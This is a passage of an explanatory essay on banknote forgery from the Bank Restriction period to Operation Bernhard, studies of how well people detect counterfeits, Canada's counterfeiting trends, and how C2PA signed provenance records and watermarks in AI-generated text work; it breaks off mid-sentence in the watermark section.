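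The historian Randall McGowen, whose research *Taking Money from Strangers* cites, counted 259,369 forged notes returned to the Bank between 1797 and 1824. He found 2,131 prosecutions over the same years, about one for every 122 notes. The count leaves out forgeries that nobody recognised or that never reached the Bank. Most of those counted were presumably recognised at the Bank, after they had passed through shops.

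The fear of forgery also harmed people with genuine notes. The magazine of 1850 reported that respectable people spent days in custody before their notes were found to be genuine. According to Dickens Journals Online, the Bank returned a note to a Mr Burnett of Portsmouth in September 1818, marked as a forgery. He was so sure it was genuine that he sent it straight back to the cashier. At a trial in Haverfordwest in Wales, a Bank inspector named Christmas swore that a note lacked the Bank's ink and watermark, was not printed from the Bank's plate, and did not carry the clerk's signature. The same article included this story in support of the view that some of those who died for the crime may have been innocent.

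Uttering, like forging, had carried the death penalty since 1725. The law required guilty knowledge, but Crosby, in *The Bank Restriction Act (1797) and Banknote Forgery*, explains that in practice defendants had to persuade the jury that they hadn't known the notes were forged. By 1801 the Bank's directors expected the Restriction to continue and feared that it would send an intolerable number of people to the gallows. Their solicitors drafted a law that created a lesser offence of knowingly possessing forged notes, with a fixed sentence of fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The Bank then offered to drop the capital charge against most defendants if they admitted possession.

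Mary England accepted this in 1814, after constables caught her and her husband with forged notes in London. He abandoned her and went to sea, and she spent nine months in prison with four young children before a ship took them to New South Wales. During those months the Bank, which had prosecuted her, paid her 10 shillings and sixpence a week. Her case was far more typical than the engravers'. The London Record Society notes that critics attacked the Bank for convicting the people who spent the notes while the major forgers escaped.

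Accounts differ on how many people were executed. The American Numismatic Association's *The Satirical Notes of George Cruikshank* gives 300 executions between 1797 and 1821, and the magazine of 1850 gives 330 in twenty-one years. Both may be too high. London's main criminal court, the Old Bailey, passed 126 death sentences for banknote crimes between 1804 and 1834, and most death sentences for property crimes at that time ended in some other punishment. But that count leaves out 1797 to 1803 and every court outside London, so the national total could still be in the hundreds.

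### Cruikshank's note and the search for a better one

In February 1818 Charlotte Newman wrote to the Bank's solicitors from the condemned cell, begging for her life. The governor and directors considered her case and declined to interfere, according to the reply printed in British History Online's *Letters, nos 301-400*.

The artist George Cruikshank said that seeing women on the gallows outside the Old Bailey moved him to protest. In 1819 he and the bookseller William Hone published the "Bank Restriction Note", which The Numismatic Bibliomania Society describes in its pieces on satirical money. It copied the layout of a Bank note, but its picture was a row of hanged people and its signature was the name of a notorious hangman. Readers had to recognise the real design at a glance to get the joke. The print also made the reformers' point that a competent engraver could easily imitate that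 design.

Members of Parliament had been making a similar case. In February 1818, according to Hansard, the printed record of debates, an MP named Grenfell blamed the executions on the large number of small notes, since the Bank prosecuted very few people over large ones. In April another member said he had heard that the Bank turned down a design by a Mr Tilloch because of its cost, and he suspected that the prosecutions cost at least as much. Crosby has found that inventors were already sending the Bank designs for counterfeit-proof notes in the months before the Restriction Act.

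The Bank, a royal commission and the Society of Arts, a body that promoted useful inventions, each began an inquiry in 1817 or 1818. The royal commission reported to Parliament in January 1819. It had started with the many plans that the Bank had received but had not thought it advisable to adopt. The *Report of the Committee of the Society of Arts* followed that same year and collected approved proposals and evidence on how to prevent forgery.

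Reformers mostly wanted to make notes hard to forge through their printing rather than their paper. If a note had pictures so fine that only a few artists in the country could engrave them, a jobbing engraver in Birmingham could not copy them. Shoppers could also check the pictures without a candle. But the shopkeeper would have to tell excellent engraving from fairly good engraving, and someone who can't read and has seen only three banknotes may be no better at that than at checking the watermark.

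In the end, the Bank changed little. The small notes disappeared when gold payments returned in 1821, and poorer people again seldom handled banknotes. The death penalty for forgery lasted until 1832. The plain "white note", printed in black on white watermarked paper, kept its basic style until the 1950s, according to British Notes' *The Search for the Inimitable Note*.

### A government copies the paper

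During the Second World War, Nazi Germany set out to damage Britain's economy by forging that white note in quantity. An early version of the plan failed, but the work continued as Operation Bernhard. In December 1942 the Germans set up a forging works at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp near Berlin. The National Archives' *Bombing bank notes* describes a workforce of experts from across Europe, many of them slave labourers and some with convictions for forging banknotes. They had whatever they needed, including paper specially made with the watermark.

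Mathison had imitated the look of a watermark because he lacked a paper mill. The German government had mills, could force skilled people to work for it, and had no reason to fear British laws about moulds. All the safeguards that made the Bank's paper hard to copy in England had depended on the forger being a private person within reach of an English court.

The forgers also had to reproduce marks that the public didn't know about. Engravers at the works found at least 150 small irregularities in the notes' design, such as a spot in the middle of the "i" in "Five". They couldn't be sure which were deliberate, so they copied them all, according to the National Bank of Belgium. Other prisoners folded and rubbed the new notes to make them look used, and stamped some as British bank branches did.

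The early forgeries were uneven, but later ones were nearly indistinguishable from real notes. A shopkeeper who held one of these later notes to the light would have taken it for real, though an expert from the Bank eventually found a couple of imperfections.

The serial numbers caused the forgers more trouble. They never worked out the Bank of England's numbering system, so they reused numbers from genuine notes. The Bank's *Operation Bernhard* dates the first detection to 1943, when a note arrived through a British bank in Morocco. The Bank kept ledgers of withdrawn notes, and a clerk saw that it had already paid a note with this number. Tiley, in *The Third Reich's Bank of England*, puts the discovery earlier. On 24 September 1942 the Bank received a bundle of forged £10 notes from the British Bank of West Africa and recorded them as the most dangerous forgeries it had ever seen. If these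 came from the same scheme, as Tiley believes, the Germans had made them before the works at Sachsenhausen opened.

The Bank could use its ledgers to detect forgeries that passed the watermark test because the ledgers recorded serial numbers. The watermark was the same on every sheet, so a forger with one good mould could copy it indefinitely, but a second note with the same serial number was suspect however good its paper was. Only the Bank had the ledgers, so the public could not use the test that worked against Operation Bernhard. A cashier in Morocco would have had to accept the note or send it to London.

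In November 1939 a Russian émigré told the British ambassador in Greece about the German forgery plan, according to Spotter Up's *Operation Bernhard*. In 1940 the Bank issued an emergency £1 note in blue, with a metal thread running through the paper. Like a watermark, the thread had to go in while the paper was forming. In 1943 Britain banned people from bringing pound notes into the country for the rest of the war, which made it harder for forgeries spent abroad to get in.

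Once the Bank knew how far the forgeries had spread, it withdrew every note worth more than £5, because honest holders had no dependable way to tell good notes from bad. The white £5 stayed in use until 1957, when a new design with stronger security features replaced it. According to Planet Banknote's *Operation Bernhard counterfeit pounds*, the £10 returned in 1964, the £20 in 1970 and the £50 in 1981.

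## How well do people check banknotes, and what keeps counterfeits rare?

Modern banknotes have many more features that anyone can check than the Bank of England's white notes did. People spot fakes fairly well when a researcher asks them to try, but few people try in ordinary life. Counterfeits stay rare because good ones are expensive to make, police close down the workshops, and machines usually catch a fake soon after someone first spends it.

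### How people do in tests

In a study for the Bank of Canada, Klein, Gadbois and Christie (2004) showed notes one at a time to members of the public, bank tellers and other professional cash handlers. Participants had up to seven seconds to judge whether each note was genuine, and they got about 80 percent right. They did best with a patch called the Optical Security Device and worst with a hidden number. They were more accurate by sight alone than by touch alone, although the cash handlers were right 74 percent of the time by touch alone.

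An overall score mixes two mistakes, missing a fake and rejecting a good note. Van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues (2016), in *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?*, counted them separately. They had 250 consumers and 261 cashiers in the Netherlands and Germany each sort 200 notes, half €20 and half €50. Twenty were counterfeits that had circulated. The notes came in five stacks of 40, and participants knew that each stack contained at least one fake.

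| Group | Fakes caught | Genuine notes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 79% | 8.3% |
| Cashiers | 88% | 4.8% |

Someone who rejected every note would catch every fake, so the first column means little without the second. The study therefore measured sensitivity, the ability to tell fakes from genuine notes, separately from bias, the general readiness to call a note fake. This distinction was needed to answer the study's main question, whether central banks should replace dirty notes sooner to help people spot counterfeits. Cashiers with cleaner sets caught an average of 0.87 more fakes out of 20, but they also rejected more genuine notes, about 10 out of 180 instead of 7 or 8. Clean notes had made them more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from genuine notes. Participants wrongly rejected brand-new notes most often, at a rate of 14.7 percent.

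Participants improved with practice and were 18.9 percentage points more likely to catch a fake in the fifth stack than in the first. People who had checked notes in the previous six months started about 10 points ahead of those who had not. By the researchers' estimates, a 25-year-old consumer would catch 89 percent of the fakes and a 65-year-old 72 percent. Extra time helped, but people who spent more than ten seconds on a note did no better than those who spent ten.

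These scores probably overstate how well the public detects counterfeits. Everyone in the experiment knew that there were fakes to find, and one note in ten was fake. The consumers had more education than average, and most of the German ones were attending events at their central bank. Van der Horst and colleagues also point out that people call notes fake more readily when fakes are common. In an earlier Dutch test, where a third of the notes were counterfeit, consumers caught 92 percent of the counterfeits but rejected 14 percent of the good notes, although half of those participants had received training. In a shop, where almost every note is good, people should be more willing to accept notes they have doubts about.

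### What people look for

Only 14 percent of the consumers in the Dutch and German experiment said they had checked a banknote in the previous six months. The share who had checked by eye and hand may be even lower, because some participants who answered yes had only used a machine.

People know only a few security features. In national surveys that van der Horst and colleagues cite, Dutch respondents named an average of 1.9 to 2.6 features without prompting. In the experiment, more than half the consumers looked at the watermark and more than half at the quality of the paper. Over 40 percent looked at the hologram and about 20 percent at the security thread. Hardly any used the number that changes colour. About 7 percent checked the signature, which isn't a security feature, and often became very confused because genuine notes carried the signatures of three different presidents of the European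 Central Bank.

People who knew more features caught more fakes. The average detection rate rose from under 80 percent among those who checked the fewest features to almost 100 percent among those who checked the most. Some of this may reflect experience or interest, but checking more features also helps because forgers can imitate any single feature well but seldom imitate all of them well on the same note. Training can also change which features people check. Cashiers used the raised print far more often than consumers did, and some of the shop chains in the study had taught their staff to feel for it.

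### How seldom a payee meets a fake

Counterfeits are now very rare in both the euro area and Britain. The European Central Bank's press release *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that about 444,000 fakes were withdrawn in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* gives a 2025 rate of less than 1 in 24,390, or about 41 per million. According to Bira (2026), a retailers' association, the number of British fakes more than doubled in a year, from 99,000 in 2024 to about 200,000, but the 2024 figure was the lowest in over thirty years.

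Members of the public receive one or two banknotes a day and a retailer about 120, according to an estimate that van der Horst and colleagues cite. Suppose that 14 in every million notes offered are fake, as the euro figure suggests. Someone who receives one note a day then meets

- 365 × 14 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.005 fakes a year,

or one fake in about 196 years. A shop that takes 120 notes every day meets one about every 20 months.

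If all of this person's notes were fifties, the expected loss from never checking would be about 26 cents a year. Consumers in the experiment spent 6.3 seconds on each note, so checking them all would take 38 minutes a year and prevent about 20 cents of that loss. Even the shop would gain little from checking by hand. At six seconds a note, it would spend twelve minutes a day to avoid losing about €31 a year.

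A careful payee would also reject many genuine notes. If consumers performed as they did in the experiment, then out of a million notes they would catch 11 of the 14 fakes and reject about 83,000 genuine ones. Only about one in 7,500 of the notes they rejected would be fake. People would soon learn that their suspicions were nearly always wrong and that challenging a customer was embarrassing.

The risk per payment is probably lower than 14 per million. That figure compares a year's counterfeits with the number of notes in circulation, but a genuine note can change hands many times in a year, while many counterfeits pass only once.

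### Machines and the central bank

Fakes often pass only once because shops deposit their takings at banks, and high-speed sorters check the notes before they go back into circulation. The Bank of England reports that this sorting finds the vast majority of counterfeits. The public and retailers hand a smaller number directly to the police. In Song China, by contrast, a good forgery could keep circulating until its issue of notes expired.

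The covert features on modern notes are meant for machines. The Bank of England runs a scheme in which companies test their cash machines against a minimum standard, and the ECB publicly backs machines that have passed its tests. Central banks also examine notes that come back to them. In the United States, the regional Federal Reserve Banks find $5 million to $10 million a year in counterfeits that everyone else has missed, according to *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015).

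Sorting machines can stop a fake from being passed on, but they don't protect the first person who accepts it. If a forger or an accomplice buys a sandwich with a fake £20 note, they have the sandwich and the change before a sorter rejects the note. The shop loses £20, and the Bank of England will not reimburse it. Reimbursement would give shops even less reason to check notes, though refusing it seems harsh when so few people could have spotted a good fake.

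Whether a forger makes money depends heavily on the first person offered the note, usually a cashier or shopkeeper. The Bank of Canada told retailers that security features work only if people use them, and that otherwise even rather poor fakes will pass. Many forgers seem to count on people not checking. Most counterfeit euros have no security features or very poor imitations, according to the ECB, yet people have accepted many of them.

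### A model of checking and forging

Quercioli and Smith built a mathematical model of this contest between forgers and payees. In the model, a payee who accepts a note loses money only if three things happen. The note is fake, the payee fails to notice, and whoever receives it next does notice. The payee chooses how much effort to spend on checking so as to keep this total as low as possible:

- cost = *e* + *κ* × (1 − *v*) × *δ* × *Δ*

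Here *e* is the cost of the effort, *κ* is the share of notes that are fake, and *v* is the chance that the payee spots a fake. *δ* is the chance that the next person or bank catches it, and *Δ* is the note's face value. A high face value makes effort more worthwhile. Careful checking by others does too, because a fake that nobody else would notice costs its holder nothing. Quercioli and Smith compare this part of the model to a game of hot potato.

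Forgers choose whether to start work and how good to make their notes. Their profit is

- profit = *f* × *x* × *Δ* − *c* − *ℓ*

where *x* is the number of notes they make, *f* is the fraction that gets into circulation, *c* is the cost of making fakes of the chosen quality, and *ℓ* is the expected cost of punishment. New forgers enter the business as long as it pays, so in the long run profit falls to zero.

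Forging more valuable notes would be more profitable unless a smaller fraction of the fakes passed, so in equilibrium people check those notes more carefully. Forgers respond with better fakes, but checking improves faster than the fakes do, so payees catch a larger share. Counterfeits of very low-value notes are rare because they aren't worth the trouble of making, and counterfeits of very high-value notes are rare because they have to be so good that few people can afford to produce them.

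The model also explains why checking never drives counterfeits out completely. If there were no fakes, nobody would bother to check, and forging would become profitable again. Tougher punishment reduces counterfeiting but also makes payees less careful. A feature that is easier to check works better, because people catch more fakes with less effort.

Quercioli and Smith tested these predictions on US records from 1995 to 2004, which covered about 8.5 million counterfeits found in circulation and 5.6 million seized before reaching it. There were about 2 counterfeits per million $1 notes in circulation, compared with 72 per million for the $20 note. The rate didn't fall for the highest US denomination as predicted, since the $100 note had the highest rate, at 81 per million. It did fall for the highest euro denomination, with the €500 note counterfeited at less than a tenth of the €200 note's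 rate.

The best evidence of how carefully people check banknotes comes from the counterfeits that reached the Federal Reserve Banks. A larger share of fake small notes than of fake large ones got that far, even though small notes are the worst forged and should be the easiest for shops and banks to catch. This would make sense if people hardly look at a $5 note. The share fell as the denomination rose to $50, but not at $100, perhaps because bank tellers missed the best fakes.

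Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. The first is that payees never mistake a genuine note for a fake, although the cashiers in the Dutch and German experiment did so 4.8 percent of the time. Such mistakes make checking less worthwhile, so real payees may check even less than the model predicts. The second is that nobody knowingly passes on a counterfeit, which many people did during the Restriction.

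### What brought Canada's counterfeits down?

Canada's experience shows how much counterfeiting can change when forging suddenly becomes easier or harder. Between 1970 and 1976 it introduced multicoloured notes, and the rate of counterfeits in circulation fell by 93 to 99 percent, depending on the denomination. Quercioli and Smith attribute this to the colour printing, which few forgers could then manage. By the 1990s many more people could do it. In *The Canadian Experience with Counterfeiting*, Chant (2004) blames better photocopiers and computer printers for the growing threat.

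The Bank of Canada reported that people passed 21,200 counterfeit notes in 1992, and its *Annual Report 2006* gives 552,700 for 2004. New designs did not stop the rise at first. The new $10 and $5 notes of 2001 and 2002 had shiny maple leaves and a number visible only at a sharp angle, according to the Canadian magazine Maclean's (2003). Klein and colleagues' participants found that hidden number the hardest feature to use. They found a patch on the older notes that shimmered from gold to green the easiest.

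People were also least likely to examine small notes. CBC News' *Counterfeit money* (2004) reported that $5, $10 and $20 notes made up 77 percent of the fakes seized in 2003, while cashiers were giving customers with $50 and $100 notes a hard time. By January 2004, 72 percent of the 2,022 people surveyed by telephone for the Bank of Canada's *Le Sondage sur la confiance dans les billets de banque* (2004) called counterfeiting a problem.

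From 2004 the Bank of Canada issued new $20, $50 and $100 notes with a metallic holographic stripe, a watermark, a security thread and a see-through number. Counterfeits fell by about three quarters in three years. The later counts come from the Bank and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), including the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026).

| Year | Counterfeits passed | Source |
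|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 21,200 | Bank of Canada |
| 2004 | 552,700 | Bank of Canada |
| 2005 | 402,568 | Bank of Canada |
| 2006 | 287,088 | Bank of Canada |
| 2007 | 141,502 | RCMP |
| 2009 | 66,687 | Bank of Canada |
| 2014 | 62,418 | RCMP |
| 2015 | 16,445 | RCMP |
| 2024 | 22,478 | RCMP |
| 2025 | 42,175 (provisional) | RCMP |

The Bank of Canada gave most of the credit to the new notes and to police who broke up several counterfeiting operations. It also mentioned stricter courts and better checking by retailers. These changes happened at about the same time, so the totals alone don't show how much each one contributed. Shao's *Modelling the Counterfeiting of Bank Notes* (2011) found almost no empirical research on counterfeiting that could help, because so little data was available.

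The best evidence that a note's design keeps counterfeits rare comes from the plastic (polymer) notes that Canada began issuing in 2011. When these made up 75 percent of the notes in circulation, their counterfeiting rate was 0.56 per million, according to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes*. Even with three billion notes in circulation, that would be fewer than 1,700 fakes. The RCMP counted 62,418 fakes of all kinds in 2014, so nearly all of them must have imitated older notes. The same police and cashiers dealt with both kinds of note, so the difference was probably due to the notes themselves. It may still overstate what polymer achieved, since forgers could keep copying the old notes.

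The effect of policing is harder to judge. The RCMP launched its national enforcement strategy only in 2007, when counterfeiting was already well into its decline, so the strategy can't have started the decline. Earlier raids may have helped, because one productive workshop can account for a large part of a country's fakes. The RCMP counted 44,389 counterfeit $20 notes passed in 2014 and only 8,707 the next year. That drop may reflect the loss of one such workshop, but the withdrawal of old paper notes could also explain some of it.

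The Canadian evidence is weakest for training, because the Bank reported that retailers had improved but didn't show how many more fakes they caught. A real effect is plausible, since participants in the Dutch and German experiment improved after handling only a few counterfeits. Training and design also work together, because a cashier has to know about the holographic stripe to use it, and a stripe is easier to learn to check than a number that shows only at a sharp angle.

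In 2024 Canada had 9 counterfeits per million notes, well below the Bank of Canada's target of 30. In a survey that year, about 95 percent of Canadians were confident their notes were genuine, according to the news site CCentral. In 2025 the number of fakes passed almost doubled, and police seized another 143,004 before anyone could spend them. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2025* announces a new $20 note with improved security features for early 2027.

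## How do signed provenance records work, and how far do they resemble a seal?

Machines do most of the checking that keeps counterfeit banknotes rare, and all of the checking of signed provenance records, because nobody can verify a digital signature by eye. A signed record resembles a seal because both link an item to whoever holds a closely guarded stamp or key. Unlike a seal, a digital signature also depends on the file's contents.

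### From the shutter to the signature

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, dated January 2026 and since followed by version 2.4, uses a similar example. The camera first writes statements about the picture, called assertions, which might include the camera's model, the location and a thumbnail of the image. According to C2PA (2025), every standard record must contain two assertions. One describes actions, such as "created" or "edited", and has a field that identifies any step done by AI. The other contains a hash that ties the record to the file.

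The record containing this hash sits inside the JPEG file, ahead of the image data, so a hash of the whole file would have to include itself. The camera therefore reserves a gap for the record, hashes everything outside the gap, and then writes the record into the gap.

The camera then hashes each assertion and lists the results in a document called the claim, which it signs with its secret key:

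- picture hash = Hash(file without the gap)
- claim = a list of hashes, one for each assertion, including the assertion that contains the picture hash
- signature = Sign(secret key, claim)

If someone repaints part of the street in the picture, the file no longer matches the picture hash. Updating the hash changes the assertion that contains it, which then no longer matches the claim. Updating the claim makes the signature invalid, and only the holder of the secret key can make a new one.

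The gap is the weak point because the picture hash doesn't cover it. C2PA requires software makers to ensure that changes there can't affect how other programs interpret the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of the system's security using version 2.2 of the specification, found that the gap allowed alterations that checking software could not detect.

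### Certificates and the trust list

A valid signature shows only that someone had the matching secret key. A forger can generate a pair of keys and use them to put a valid signature on a false record, so the checker also needs to know whose key it was.

This information comes from a certificate, a signed document in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular signer. The camera puts its certificate in the record. If a larger authority certified the one that issued it, the camera includes that second certificate too. The chain of certificates should end at an authority that the checker's software already trusts. Web browsers use the same method to confirm that what appears to be a bank's website belongs to that bank.

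C2PA maintains a trust list of approved certificate authorities. A trader in Song China had to remember what the prefecture's stamp looked like, but someone looking at the flood photograph can have software check its certificate against the list. The software should also let people add other authorities, and may let them keep an "address book" of signers they know personally. A newspaper could use an address book to recognise a freelancer whose certificate wasn't issued by an authority on C2PA's list.

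C2PA also runs a Conformance Program for companies that make cameras, editing software and checking tools. The companies sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products follow the rules, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. Products that create records must also meet security requirements at one of several levels. The certificate authority writes the level into the certificate, so anyone checking a record can see how well the maker protected the signing process.

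According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the program ensures that products behave consistently. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that, under version 0.1 of the program, C2PA certified products without technical review or defined requirements, and approved checking tools gave inconsistent results. C2PA adopted some of their recommendations in version 2.3 of the specification, but approval is still weaker evidence than an independent test of the product.

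### The viewer's check

When a reader opens the flood photograph in software that supports Content Credentials, the software recalculates the hashes and tests the signature with the public key in the certificate. It then follows the chain of certificates and looks for any sign that an authority has withdrawn one. C2PA defines three results for the record:

- *Well-formed* means that the record follows the rules for its format and contents.
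- *Valid* means that it is also unchanged since signing, and that the signer's certificate was in date and not known to be withdrawn.
- *Trusted* means that the certificate also leads back to an authority the software accepts.

A forger's home-made record could be valid but should not be trusted. The difference between valid and trusted is easy to miss because, in everyday English, a "valid" document sounds reliable. In its guide, C2PA expects software to show readers a simple badge or icon, so the badge's designer has to make the difference clear.

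The photograph will probably pass through an editor's computer before it reaches the reader. Cropping it changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing software therefore checks the camera's record before the edit, then writes a new record that includes the old one and the result of the check. The reader usually can't repeat the check, because they don't have the original file.

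Song officials did something similar when they exchanged old notes for new ones. The holder of a new note could not examine the old one and relied on the clerk who had. If an editor crops the photograph in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials and then returns it to one that does, the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop as well.

### What a valid record proves

A valid and trusted record proves that the holder of a recognised certificate signed it, and that nobody has changed the protected part of the file since. For the flood photograph, the signer is probably the camera or its maker. The basic specification does not cover the photographer's identity, although extensions can. Leaving out the name helps someone who films police violence and would be in danger if the file named them. A human rights group can also remove identifying details from an earlier record, as long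 as the new record discloses the removal.

Signers vouch only for the assertions they made themselves, which the claim separates from those they gathered. For example, a camera maker might vouch that its camera took the picture, but not that the caption the photographer typed in is accurate.

Like any mark of origin, a signed provenance record doesn't prove that the scene in a photo was real. A street might be a film set, or the photographer might have pointed the camera at a screen.

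Records from AI services have a similar limit. Anthropic says its mark on a file means that Claude processed the file. People use Claude to convert and translate documents as well as to create them, so a report that a person wrote may also have the mark.

### The seal and the signature

A seal's impression doesn't depend on what is written beside it, so a seal could not have exposed the highwayman who altered the numbers and dates on stolen Bank of England notes in 1758. A digital signature covering those details would no longer have matched them, so anyone at an inn who could check the signature would have detected the change.

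A seal's impression shows a forger what shape to carve, but a signature doesn't reveal the secret key, because working backwards to it is too hard. In RSA, one of the methods that C2PA permits, the issuer chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product:

- *n* = *p* × *q*

Anyone who discovered *p* and *q* could work out the secret key. Multiplying 61 by 53 is easy, but finding the two primes that multiply to 3,233 takes some trial and error, and the difference in difficulty grows quickly as the numbers get longer. C2PA requires *n* to be at least 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits. The issuer can safely publish *n* as long as nobody finds a fast enough way to recover *p* and *q* from it.

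Signed provenance records most resemble seals in that both depend on guarding one object. Like a clerk with a borrowed seal, someone who obtains a camera's secret key can produce marks that pass every test. The theft of a key may be harder to notice than the theft of a seal, because the owner of a copied key still has the original. But a maker can give every camera a different key, so that one theft does not cast doubt on every picture from that maker's cameras.

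An authority that learns of a theft can revoke the certificate, declaring that people should no longer rely on it, much as a Song official who knew that a seal was missing could warn the exchange counters. C2PA recommends that the signing software check with the authority whether the certificate is still valid and store the result in the record. A camera without an internet connection can't do this when it signs, so C2PA allows someone to add the result later. Golaszewski and colleagues found these arrangements inadequate, and found that approved checking tools accepted records signed with certificates known to be compromised.

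### Expiry dates and new series

Certificates expire, much as each issue of jiaozi did, and the signer then needs a new one for later files, usually with a new pair of keys. Replacing certificates limits how long a stolen key is useful and lets the issuer adopt better protection.

C2PA uses time-stamps so that the flood photograph's record can still be verified after the camera's certificate expires. A time-stamping authority, which must be on a separate trust list, signs a statement that the record existed at a certain moment. Software can then check whether the certificate was in date when the camera signed, even if it has since expired.

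Without a time-stamp, the software has to check the certificate against today's date, so the record becomes invalid once the certificate expires. A photographer who was offline during the flood can have a time-stamp added later, but only before the certificate expires. Holders of Song jiaozi faced a similar deadline for exchanging their notes, but the new notes would also expire, whereas a time-stamped photograph needs no further renewal.

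C2PA also puts dates on entries in the trust list. If it stops trusting an authority from a certain day, records with earlier time-stamps can still pass. This works only if the time-stamps are reliable. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an adversary could alter the time-stamp in version 2.2 because the signing and checking software did not have to agree on it.

### When the mathematics ages

Replacing a key does not help if the signing method becomes weak, because an adversary could calculate the new secret key from the new public key. The issuer would have to change the algorithm, as central banks changed their printing methods once cheap copiers could imitate the old ones.

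On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on such weaknesses. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the flaws to the US government and were withholding their methods. They now planned to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

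The companies named no algorithms, so their statement is not evidence that Content Credentials are affected. It does make the ability to change algorithms more urgent. The signature methods in version 2.3 are all older ones that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a signature method from the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist such computers. The two companies say their findings do not affect those standards. C2PA is waiting for widely used software libraries to offer stable support for ML-DSA and has given no date.

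A new algorithm can have weaknesses too. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in everyday use. A comment that Willison (2026) posted the next day welcomed the timing, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms and could now test them harder.

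Old photographs are harder to protect than new ones. If a signing algorithm failed in 2030, an adversary could sign a false picture and claim that a camera took it in 2026. A genuine time-stamp from 2026 would still distinguish the real flood photograph if the time-stamping authority had used an algorithm that was still secure. C2PA also allows later time-stamps, so an archive could add stronger ones before the old algorithm failed, but someone would have to do this for each file. A camera maker cannot recall every copy of a photograph the way a central bank can withdraw a weak series and give holders new notes.

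### Who signs pictures now

Adoption began with a few cameras and creative tools. By 2024, AI image generators such as Adobe's Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E were attaching Content Credentials, according to Collomosse and Parsons. C2PA announced on 28 July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee, but membership does not mean that every TikTok video has a record.

As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still photographs but not video. Sony's cameras sign each photo when it is taken, and the company can also check whether the subject was three-dimensional, which helps expose a photograph of a screen. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now buy a licence to share this proof of capture. Google's Pixel 10 phone also signs its photos.

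In September 2026 Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro with a camera mode called Reference Image, which signs the sensor data as the phone takes the picture. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), Apple's cloud service then develops the image and adds an Apple signature, so anyone checking the image has to trust Apple instead of C2PA's list. Some developers objected that a user could still photograph a screen, and that the promise of anonymity depended on Apple's cloud. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed the feature. He and his colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS had begun building similar tools about fifteen years earlier, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. They had spoken to Apple around 2016.

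AI companies now have a legal reason to sign the provenance records of AI-generated content. The EU's code of practice on marking such content commits the companies that join it to digitally signed metadata, with a time-stamp when the time is available to the system. The code doesn't name a standard, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the requirement. Anthropic has joined the code, and by late 2026 all 19 Claude models on its published list supported Content Credentials. Claude attaches them to files in supported formats, such as PNG and JPEG.

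## How do watermarks inside AI-generated content work, and how far do they resemble watermarks in paper?

Content Credentials are stored next to a picture in the same file, so a screenshot doesn't include them. A digital watermark is in the content itself, whether in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. People can't see or hear it, and software finds it by measuring a faint pattern that has a small probability of arising by chance.

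The term "watermark" spread from paper to digital media in the 1990s. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) traces invisible watermarks to a 1994 conference paper called "A Digital Watermark". Some early methods hid a message in the least important bits of each pixel, where ordinary image processing easily destroyed it. Text is harder to mark than pictures because changing one letter makes a spelling mistake, while a very slight change to a pixel is invisible.

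### Choosing the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey" but is unlikely to continue with "sugary". A random number normally determines which of the two suitable words the model writes.

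A text watermark replaces that random number with one that the issuer can recompute later. Software combines a secret key with the preceding few words to determine which tokens are favored next. The favored tokens change with every word, so "grey" may be favored in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. To test a passage, a detector with the same key recomputes the favored tokens at each point and counts how often they appear. They appear more often in the marked model's text than in text by a person who doesn't know the key, where they occur at about the rate expected by chance.

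Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game feels no different to them, but someone with a record of the moves could recognise the digits.

### Counting favoured words

The simplest scheme to explain comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model writes each token, software computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. In the strictest version, the model can use only green tokens. This makes the mark easy to detect but spoils the text when the only suitable word is red. After "Barack", for instance, the model might be unable to write "Obama".

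The practical version therefore only adds the same amount to every green token's score before the model calculates its probabilities. The model will probably choose a green word when several would fit, but if one word is nearly certain, the model will still choose it even when it is red.

The detector needs the rule for making the lists, but not the model. If each list contains half the vocabulary, unmarked text of *T* tokens should have about *T*/2 green ones. The detector measures how far the actual number, *G*, is above that:

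- *z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

The bottom line of the fraction is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies by chance. For a passage of 200 tokens with 130 green ones,

- *z* = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Chance alone would give a score this high about once in 90,000 unmarked texts. A passage of 20 tokens with 13 green ones has the same proportion, 65 percent, but

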